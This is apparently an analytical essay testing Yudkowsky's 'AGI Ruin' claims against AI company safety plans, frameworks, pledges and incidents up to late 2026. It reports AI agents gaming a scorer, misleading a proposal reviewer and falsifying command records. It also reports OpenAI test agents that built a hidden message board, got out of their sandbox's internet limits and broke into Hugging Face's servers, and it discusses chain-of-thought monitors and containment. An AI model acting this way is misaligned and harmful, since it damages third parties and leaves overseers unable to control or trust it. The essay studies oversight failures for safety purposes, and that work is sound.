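For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven failures for which the researchers submitted ideas, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues say. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which favors lucky scores.

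The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping for a higher score by chance, but in eight it had tried to mislead the system that reviewed its proposals. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the attempts, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal them in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

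In most of the experiment a strong model fixed much weaker ones, but a company would need the reverse for superhuman AI. In one smaller test of the reverse, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72%. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 are only two points apart (156 and 158) on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Sonnet 5 was also optimizing for the same automated audit that produced the 65% figure, which may inflate the result.

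The paper's main limit, stated in its title, is that people had already characterized all ten failures well enough to build tests for them. Chen and colleagues chose such failures partly because work on them is comparatively safe to automate. They cite Bowkis and colleagues' objection and accept that their own results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. They also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

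They also warn that the most serious failures may appear only when an agent works for days at a time, so each experiment on them would take far longer than 30 minutes. Because capabilities are easier to measure, alignment could improve more slowly than they do, even if the automated researchers do everything people ask of them. The study suggests that the early stage of the chain is practical, but gives little new reason to think the same of the later stage, in which agents judge what the evidence means.

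### What outside reviewers think of the plans

The existential safety section of the AI Safety Index comes closest to an independent grade for these plans. The Future of Life Institute recruited seven reviewers for the July 2026 edition, including Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing. They graded nine companies on 37 indicators, four of them about existential safety, using published material and the companies' answers to a survey. Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that xAI and three other companies did not return the survey. Each reviewer decided how to weight the evidence, and the institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

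The table gives the marks of the five frontier companies in the two most recent editions.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Existential safety, December 2025 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D or lower | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | D or lower | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D or lower | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | F | F |
| xAI | D | F | F | F |

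The July marks and the earlier overall grades come from the Future of Life Institute's scorecard, and the existential safety marks for December 2025 come from The Independent. The institute said at the time that no company had a plan for safe superintelligence, according to Tech Brew's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group’s latest report card* (2025). The scorecard's first edition, from December 2024, gave Anthropic a C overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a D+, and xAI a D-, according to United Nations University.

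Anthropic and OpenAI have improved slightly on existential safety since December 2025, though a change of a step or so in an average of seven opinions does not mean much. Existential safety was still the industry's weakest subject in July. The reviewers credited the companies with constructive attempts but called the attempts "entirely inadequate". They also doubted that looking inside models or reading their written reasoning would be enough, because "detection is not prevention". One reviewer, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, called the lack of progress toward credible safety plans scandalous.

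The institute that published these grades campaigns for limits on AI (in 2023 it organized an open letter in favor of a six-month pause) and chose the reviewers itself, so they may have graded more harshly than another panel would have. The grades also use evidence only up to 3 June 2026, before Anthropic's experiment, OpenAI's guidelines on training and Amodei's last two essays.

Christiano's opinion is more recent and harder to attribute to hostility, since he now sits on OpenAI's board. In September 2026 he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. In a November lecture series, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he called the current fixes for misbehaving models "promising but partial". The introduction to the lectures describes his research center's work as a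 theoretical backup plan for alignment, in case today's methods fail completely.

### The verdict on item 42

The strongest reading of the list's claim about plans is that no frontier company has published any plan for surviving AGI. That seems to have been true in June 2022, but it was false by July 2023 at the latest, when OpenAI published its plan for an automated alignment researcher. DeepMind's 2025 paper is a second clear counterexample.

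The weak reading, that no published plan withstands the obvious objections, has held throughout. The UK government's researchers, the index's reviewers and Mowshowitz worked from different documents, and all found that the companies have not shown how they would establish that a superhuman system is safe. They have probably all read Yudkowsky, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. Anthropic's own researchers accept the limitation, and DeepMind's treat supervising superhuman systems as an unsolved problem, which matters more. The companies know about the gap and are working on it, but they have not closed it. As of December 2026, the claim about plans has partly held, because only the weak reading survives.

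Yudkowsky also said that relatively few organizations even see the need for a pretend plan, and this claim has held up less well. Three of the five frontier companies (OpenAI, DeepMind and, more loosely, Anthropic) have published something that resembles a plan, so by the standard set earlier, the claim narrowly fails for December 2026. It would be more accurate for a wider group, because four of the nine companies in the index (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) have not published even a full safety framework.

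## Do published safety frameworks change what the companies do?

A safety framework ties a model's safeguards to what the model can do, and covers less than a plan for superhuman AI. No frontier company had published one by June 2022. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers with frameworks, several of which had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to write one.

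That count is further evidence against Yudkowsky's pretend-plan claim, if the claim is taken literally. But the frameworks are more than a show only if some company did something expensive because its framework required it.

### From a threat to a decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, bases each rule on a threat. One threat is that someone with at most an undergraduate science education uses an AI model to make a chemical or biological weapon. A model reaches the matching capability threshold if it can significantly help such a person. Staff evaluate new models to judge whether they reach it. For those that do, Anthropic commits to running classifiers (programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers), limiting who gets exemptions from them, paying outsiders to look for jailbreaks, and guarding the model against theft.

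The evaluation step is easy to get wrong. On its page about the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists where it fell short in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason in writing before it answers. Without these techniques, a test can make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it reported them itself. Still, the missing techniques would have taken little effort to include, so leaving them out suggests some carelessness. In the next version of the policy, Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, saying the shorter one had led to rushed work.

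By February 2026 the company had written that it would now have to rely on judgments "more subjective than we would like" to confidently rule out that its models had reached one of its thresholds for automating AI research.

When a model passes a threshold and the safeguards are not ready, Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer make the final decision about what to do. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to hold it to its public mission, need to approve the decision only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers create anyway. The policy has no formal waiver, but the board can amend it after consulting the trust. Anthropic therefore writes the rules, tests the models, judges the safeguards and can change the rules after seeing the results.

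### Three frameworks and their escape clauses

OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023. The latest version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has two thresholds for each danger, High and Critical. Models that reach High need safeguards before release, and those that reach Critical also need them during development. At Critical, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the fourth version since May 2024, and its thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels.

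| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Main dangers | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Misuse; misalignment and automated AI research, now a single category |
| If safeguards are missing | Explains its decision in a published risk report; must delay only in certain scenarios involving rivals | Holds back release (High) or development (Critical) | Holds back release until an internal body accepts the argument for safety |
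| Who decides | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Chief executive or a delegate, with advice from a safety group and oversight by a board committee | Internal governance bodies |
| Effect of rivals' conduct | Stricter if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or if rivals are demonstrably safe | May loosen if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Adoption may depend on whether other companies do the same (February 2025 version) |

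OpenAI added its clause about rivals in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if another laboratory had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. The change was smaller than this suggests, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. OpenAI also said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that before loosening its requirements it would confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.

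Under Anthropic's clauses, by contrast, rivals' conduct can make its rules stricter. Anthropic will delay development if it has or will soon have a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay will last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The company will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument and it can't match them. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to know whether either scenario applies.

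Clauses like these could hold an industry to a high standard or a low one. Suppose three companies each promise strict safeguards for as long as the other two have them. If all three are strict, none has an excuse to relax. If one relaxes, the other two may follow without breaking their promises, and if none is strict, all three are still keeping them. The outcome depends on whether the companies can see what the others are doing, which they mostly can't.

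Outside reviewers have also found the frameworks vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the clearer structure of the 2025 version but criticizes OpenAI for not stating how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* praises a stricter security standard but calls the new governance section thin, with little accountability to anyone outside the company.

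### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's framework had its hardest test in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reported that the company had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. The company based this on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026).

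OpenAI went further on 1 September, when it wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra became the first model OpenAI had designated Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber abilities. OpenAI warned everyone else that the safeguards might mistake legitimate work for an attack, even work unrelated to security. ChatGPT users might have to review a flagged action, while a task running through the API would stop.

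In item 43 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky complains about people who shrug off a lethal problem and wait for experimental evidence. Here, OpenAI acted on a suspicion more than three weeks before it was confident the suspicion was right. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. Outsiders have only OpenAI's word for that figure and for the pause, though customers can see when their tasks stop.

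The framework was not the only reason OpenAI strengthened its safeguards. In July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both that incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons. OpenAI would probably have tightened security after such an embarrassing incident even without a framework, but it would have been less likely to put its own highest danger label on a product just before launch. A desire to advertise the model's capabilities by calling it dangerous doesn't explain why OpenAI would interrupt the work of paying customers.

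The designation changed how OpenAI released Astra but did not stop the release. On the day it called the model Critical, OpenAI also said a broadly available version was coming soon. OpenAI itself decided the safeguards were good enough, and a framework without outside judges is weakest at that step.

### Safety cases and the rules OpenAI is rewriting

OpenAI promised in August to rewrite the framework it had just applied. By early December it had apparently not published a new version, although its practices had changed a good deal. There was also a dispute about who was carrying out the old version. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, and OpenAI replied that the team still existed.

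The most important change is the move to safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators of dangerous industries such as nuclear power have long asked for them. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for developers to have one before continuing frontier runs of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model is rewarded for completing tasks well. This would extend the rules to a stage that most frameworks neglect. If the threshold applies only to release, a company can train a dangerous model and use it internally for months before any rule takes effect, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test.

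OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, said that the company had introduced safety cases and described the process around them. A model must pass one safety review before employees can use it and another before public release. During research, the model has no live internet access, and OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the same containment. OpenAI monitors all internal use in which a model has tools. The company said that these requirements slow its releases and that it was holding back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its standards.

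A safety case requires a developer to argue successfully that the danger is under control before it may continue. Under a simple threshold rule, the developer may continue until a test shows danger, so a test that misses the danger lets it go ahead. Anthropic has moved toward the safety-case approach. Its earlier policies listed the controls that each level of capability would need, but it found such lists too rigid for future models and now asks for a "strong argument" instead.

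The weakness is that somebody has to judge the argument. Bowkis and colleagues' warning about automated research applies here too, because ten reassuring tests that share a flaw make a persuasive but mistaken case. Anthropic concedes that companies may differ greatly on what counts as a good risk assessment, and thinks that third parties with authority over all frontier developers should ideally decide. OpenAI said in November that an internal advisory group "may" review decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, so even internal review seems optional.

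OpenAI's leaders have since asked for common rules. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes their proposal that every company prove its safeguards are adequate before its models pass any agreed capability limit. They would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits that laboratories can hardly compare their perplexity scores, and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits. Its main argument is the commercial one that common standards would let a company take precautions without falling behind competitors that take fewer.

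### Why Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

From 2023 until early 2026, Anthropic's policy contained a stronger rule than any it contains now. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk below acceptable levels. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe this as a commitment to pause. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment.

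Anthropic's main reason is that the overall risk depends on what every developer does. It argues that if it paused development to build safeguards while others continued without them, the least careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

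Anthropic's reasoning is very close to Yudkowsky's argument in items 5 to 7 of *AGI Ruin* that one careful developer's restraint achieves nothing lasting. He concluded that somebody would have to stop everyone else, while Anthropic decided to stay near the frontier of AI development and push for rules that bind everyone.

The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic admits that the situation the argument describes "has not yet arisen". It gave up the pledge because it expected the pledge to become harmful. That can be read as candor, since withdrawing a promise early is better than breaking it later. But the pledge was only going to matter when keeping it hurt the company, and the competition was already well known in 2023.

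Some critics made roughly this point. They said Anthropic employees had repeatedly told them that the policy would hold the company to its commitments even when it was tempted to break them, and that they had trusted Anthropic partly for that reason. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, included the dropped commitment in a list of grievances that Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei answered with a list of Anthropic's choices, including strict filtering of biological questions, the delayed release of a model called Mythos, a clash with the US Department of War and support for export controls. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic gave up a lot by making these choices, though he thinks other considerations forced it to make several of them.

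In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate, and it now writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing even where no rule requires it. But it had always had that freedom, and the old pledge was useful to outsiders because it required the company to stop.

In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals. It calls the goals public targets and "not hard commitments", and hopes that publishing them will make staff put them ahead of commercial work. This may be happening, since Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished one goal in October, almost three months early. The goal was to build an automated system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward program combined. Anthropic chose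 the goal and assessed the result itself, so meeting it is weaker evidence than keeping the pledge would have been.

The February rewrite also had a small precedent. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for the next level of models so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee able to steal a model. It argued that the dangers at that level did not call for such protection. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. The argument may have been right, but a standard does little to constrain a company that can narrow it just before first applying it.

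None of this shows that Anthropic's leaders lack a voice of caution. A pledge to stop could cost an AI company more money than almost any other promise, so commercial pressure explains its removal almost as well as neglect does. Anthropic itself gives competition as the reason.

### The threshold that Anthropic met in November

The rewrite began to matter within nine months, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. On 10 November 2026 it amended its prospectus to state that it had met its threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared successive versions of the prospectus. In October Anthropic had warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it happened, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

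A company can meet this threshold in two ways under Anthropic's policy. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic says they are not close to doing. Or the company could observe or expect AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, with further acceleration likely. Twice the normal rate means two years of compounding progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which makes models effectively 9 times larger. A year at double the rate would make them effectively 9 × 9 = 81 times larger.

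Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR read the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In the same example, this would give 9 to the power of 1.97, or about 76 times instead of 81. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they had not.

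The margin is so small that the wording of the rule can decide the outcome, and Anthropic had revised that wording on 8 July. The revision specified that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if AI tools were making research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic says it made the change because the threshold should catch the start of runaway self-improvement, which it admits it has found hard to define. The revision may well be an improvement, but Anthropic was changing a rule that governs its own conduct, one week before the date that METR examined.

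Outsiders cannot check the November decision properly either, because Anthropic based it on what it expects from future models. METR had spent weeks with the company's internal data, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. McCandlish is also Anthropic's responsible scaling officer (NDTV, *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*), so he is one of the two people who decide whether the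 company's risk assessments are adequate.

Version 2.2 also had a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI development. If the old pledge had still been in force, Anthropic would probably have had to show in November that it had adequate safeguards, or stop. Version 3.4 requires it to carry out ambitious security research, keep and analyze logs of all critical AI development, test its models' alignment systematically, and report the results, with outside review. These requirements are substantial, and Anthropic had started some of the work months before, but it can proceed before the work succeeds. The clause about being clearly in the lead is unlikely to apply. OpenAI also reports that AI is speeding up its research, so Anthropic could hardly claim clear evidence that no competitor is near.

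Anthropic slowed down in several ways. In an essay on 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days before using new frontier models to help improve their successors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days for the industry. Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, pushed back the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Amodei presented the measures as voluntary first steps toward the legislation he wants, not as requirements of Anthropic's policy.

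### A separate document for California

Most of these promises have no legal force. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which could have made the companies' existing policies legally binding. Anthropic meets the requirement with a compliance framework separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and explains in a footnote to the policy that the law defines catastrophic risk differently. Calvin objects that the compliance framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on models used only internally. He says Anthropic was the first company to write a separate framework.

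OpenAI did the same in May 2026, when it published a Frontier Governance Framework for California's law and the European Union's code of practice, and kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that "go beyond current legal requirements" (OpenAI, 2026). One innocent reason to separate the documents is that a company facing penalties for every ambitious promise will promise less, and a separate legal document lets it make more ambitious promises elsewhere. But the separation also means that the promises most relevant to a catastrophe, such as halting development of a Critical model, are probably the ones that a court can't enforce.

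### For show, binding, or binding until costly?

The frameworks have changed what companies do, but they are not binding in the ordinary sense. OpenAI restricted its most capable model, accepted a large computing overhead and interrupted its customers' work, all in the terms and at the threshold it had published sixteen months earlier. Anthropic, however, removed the central promise of its policy once it believed that keeping that promise might mean falling behind.

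"Binding until costly" is the closest of the three, although the Astra safeguards were costly too. Anthropic and OpenAI have both given up computing power and staff time and accepted delays. But Anthropic would not keep an open-ended obligation to stop while its rivals continued, and OpenAI's clause about rivals could release it from its own obligation. This conclusion rests on one clear case at each company. Google DeepMind's framework has not faced a comparable test in public, so nobody outside the company can say whether it would follow the framework in a similar case.

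Yudkowsky's claim about pretend plans is therefore less accurate here than it was for plans for superhuman AI. It was a fair description of June 2022, but it is wrong for 2026. By December of that year, most frontier companies had seen the need to publish a framework, and at least two had changed expensive decisions in ways consistent with what they published.

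## Do the companies find flaws before they cause harm?

A safety framework only helps if somebody notices the danger it covers. According to the caution claim, the people building AI do not look for serious flaws in their own work until an outsider or an accident prompts them. There was little evidence for or against this in 2022, but there is much more now because models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into real computer systems during tests in 2026.

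### Security mindset and ordinary paranoia

In item 39, Yudkowsky invokes the security mindset, which the cryptographer Schneier (2008) explained in *The Security Mindset* with a story about an ant farm. He and a friend opened the box and found no ants, only a card to send off with an address so that the company could mail some. His friend was surprised that anyone can get ants by mail, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to any address he wrote down. He argued that engineers think about how to make a thing work, while people with a security mindset think about how to make it fail. He suspected that this habit is much harder to teach than technical knowledge.

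Some of Yudkowsky's readers objected that good engineers think about failure all the time. Another replied that engineers mostly plan for failures nobody intends, such as a flood or a lightning strike, whereas security experts plan for failures that somebody intelligent causes deliberately. That difference limits his comparison between AI and bridges, because a capable AI agent, unlike a river, may search its surroundings for a way to finish its task.

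Yudkowsky made a similar point with arithmetic in a fictional dialogue, MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017). A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has 2^8000 possible inputs, or about 10^2400. If 10^100 of these make it misbehave, a random input has a one in 10^2300 chance of doing so, and testing a billion random inputs a second would not find one before the end of the universe. Someone who understands the program and deliberately searches for such an input might still find one, even with no hostile intent.

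The dialogue divides security mindset into two skills. Yudkowsky calls the easier one "ordinary paranoia", which means imagining attacks and blocking each of them. For example, a programmer who worries that thieves will read a file of passwords encrypts the file and hides the key somewhere else. Hiding seven keys would add little, because a thief who can find two can probably read the whole disk. The harder skill is defending against mistakes in one's own assumptions. A programmer with this skill stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled form that can confirm the password but does not reveal it. The passwords then stay safe even if the programmer was wrong to assume that nobody could read the file.

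The two kinds of programmer also react differently to small failures. If a strange input crashes a system but exposes no data, an ordinary paranoid will fix more urgent things first. Someone with the harder skill sees that the system did something it shouldn't have been able to do, so their beliefs about it must be wrong. In a sequel, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), Yudkowsky says ordinary paranoia may be enough for a simple system with well-known protections, but not for a system so new that its builders have to invent their own best practices. Frontier AI fits the second description fairly well.

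Yudkowsky admits in the dialogue that the line between the skills is fuzzy and that he doesn't know how to teach the harder one. Outsiders can't observe how a company's staff think, either. They can observe what the company does when something goes wrong, and five questions about that bear on the caution claim:

- Did the company foresee the failure?
- Who noticed it?
- How soon?
- Did the company disclose it unprompted?
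- Did it fix the whole class of fault, or only the fault that caused the trouble?

The questions are about companies because one cautious employee achieves little alone. A reader of Schneier's essay recalled working for a firm that controlled the heating in public buildings. He repeatedly told his boss that anyone could dial into the computer, switch off the alarms on a school's boiler and blow it up. The boss did nothing until the release of *WarGames*, a film about teenagers dialing into a military computer.

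### Sixty days of warnings at OpenAI

The best-documented incident is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit security flaws by itself. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they set up an improvised message board, got online and attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

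OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message on an improvised message board to 12 May, 60 days before the attack began. By late May an internal team had seen an agent using the board and other agents reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the board to move through the network. As Axios reported, the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

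On 4 July the agents' activity brought down an internal service. The next day the security team opened an incident, blocked one known route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. The people leading the response did not know the board existed or why it mattered, although on-call staff had traced suspicious activity to it eight days earlier. OpenAI then restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had a new board and internet access again, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

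In the dialogue's terms, OpenAI had ordinary paranoia. It ran the agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), switched off their internet access and tested the isolation beforehand. But the outage showed that its beliefs about the isolation were false. OpenAI repaired the fault it knew about, and that patch lasted about three days. In item 12 of the 2022 list, which MIRI kept in its revised version, Yudkowsky warned that problems may "recur after being suppressed by a first patch", though he was writing about far more intelligent systems.

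OpenAI can fairly say that it could not have checked for the software flaws the agents used, because nobody had known about them. But someone with a security mindset would have asked what would happen if the isolation failed for any reason, and made sure that somebody would notice.

OpenAI had already built monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. It used them on many of its frontier training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had improved the monitors it used in its investigation with hindsight. Still, the signs were not subtle. One agent wrote that it was attacking a third party, possibly outside the scope of its task, and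 others refused to take part because they could see that the activity was unethical.

The agents were trying to cheat on their tasks, which was also a familiar motive. About a decade earlier, OpenAI had published a famous example of this reward hacking, in which a game-playing agent circled a lagoon collecting points instead of finishing a boat race. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the attack. OpenAI gave persistent agents tasks that might be impossible, trained some of them in ways that rewarded cheating, and removed the safeguards it uses for customers. It had a good reason to remove them, which was to measure what the models could do at full strength, but this meant running the riskiest version of its model with the least supervision. In a later test, the system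 prompt and software that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT made attempts to compromise infrastructure over 100 times rarer.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did and reported it publicly on 16 July, without OpenAI's help. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, and it connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, nine days after the attack began and seven days after it ended. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed the discovery from OpenAI's August conference talk. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that it had already done so. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role quickly, on 21 July, one day after making the connection.

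### How long the other incidents took to come out

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), reported that a malicious software package from one of the models had run on 15 systems. The disclosure came 91 to 120 days after the earliest of these tests, depending on its date in April.

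In another case, AI agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. The Australian government received a report of this 84 days later, on 10 September. The delay could mean that nobody noticed for a long time, or that somebody noticed and kept quiet. Either way, from 21 July, when OpenAI announced what its agents had done, every AI developer had a strong reason to search its records. The report came 51 days after that announcement.

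The remaining case involves Meta and Google models in tests run by Irregular, a company that examines AI systems for security risks. Axios reported that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta and Anthropic both acknowledged that their models had hacked real systems during testing.

The table applies the five questions to all four cases and gives no score where the evidence is too thin.

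| | OpenAI agents and Hugging Face (July) | Australian Medicare portal (June) | Anthropic's misconfigured tests (from April) | Meta and Google models in Irregular's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the company foresee it? | No, though staff saw warning signs from late May | No score | No; its audits had not led it to expect such severe misalignment | No score |
| Who noticed? | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | No score | No score | No score |
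| How soon? | 9 days to trace, 10 to disclose | 84 days until the government received a report | 91 to 120 days until disclosure | No score |
| Did the company disclose it unprompted? | Partly; Hugging Face had already reported the attack | No score | Partly; it came forward 9 days after OpenAI | Partly; Meta spoke after the Hugging Face attack |
| Did it fix the whole class of fault? | It made broad repairs, which METR did not review | No score | No score | No score |

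The order of events matters more than the missing scores. Anthropic's tests had been going wrong since April, but it disclosed the breaches only after OpenAI had disclosed its own. One company's accident may have led others to check their records. If so, the flaws came to light in the way the caution claim predicts. But Anthropic may also have been investigating for some time, and the dates may be a coincidence.

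OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were all testing their models when these breaches happened. That counts in their favor, since a company unconcerned about danger would not pay for such tests. However, while looking for dangers in the models, they overlooked the risks of the tests themselves.

### What METR and Redwood Research were able to judge

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, investigated the Hugging Face attack. Their work assesses the agents, though people often cite it as the independent verdict on OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices. They studied about 1,300 transcripts and took no payment from OpenAI. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

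In a summary published under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and that 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They mistakenly believed that the scorer would reject answers they got by cheating. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of what a command did, though the cases the investigators saw were all crude trials that a reader would easily spot. The agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. These findings suggest that a monitor would have had a good chance of catching this attack, but a worse chance of catching one by agents that had practiced for longer.

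The investigators reached no conclusion about OpenAI's precautions. Their agreement with the company excluded from their review the effectiveness of its safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out, and did not check its claims. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at the period from 7 to 13 July. That period leaves out every warning that OpenAI missed between 12 May and 5 July, and the last part of the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July.

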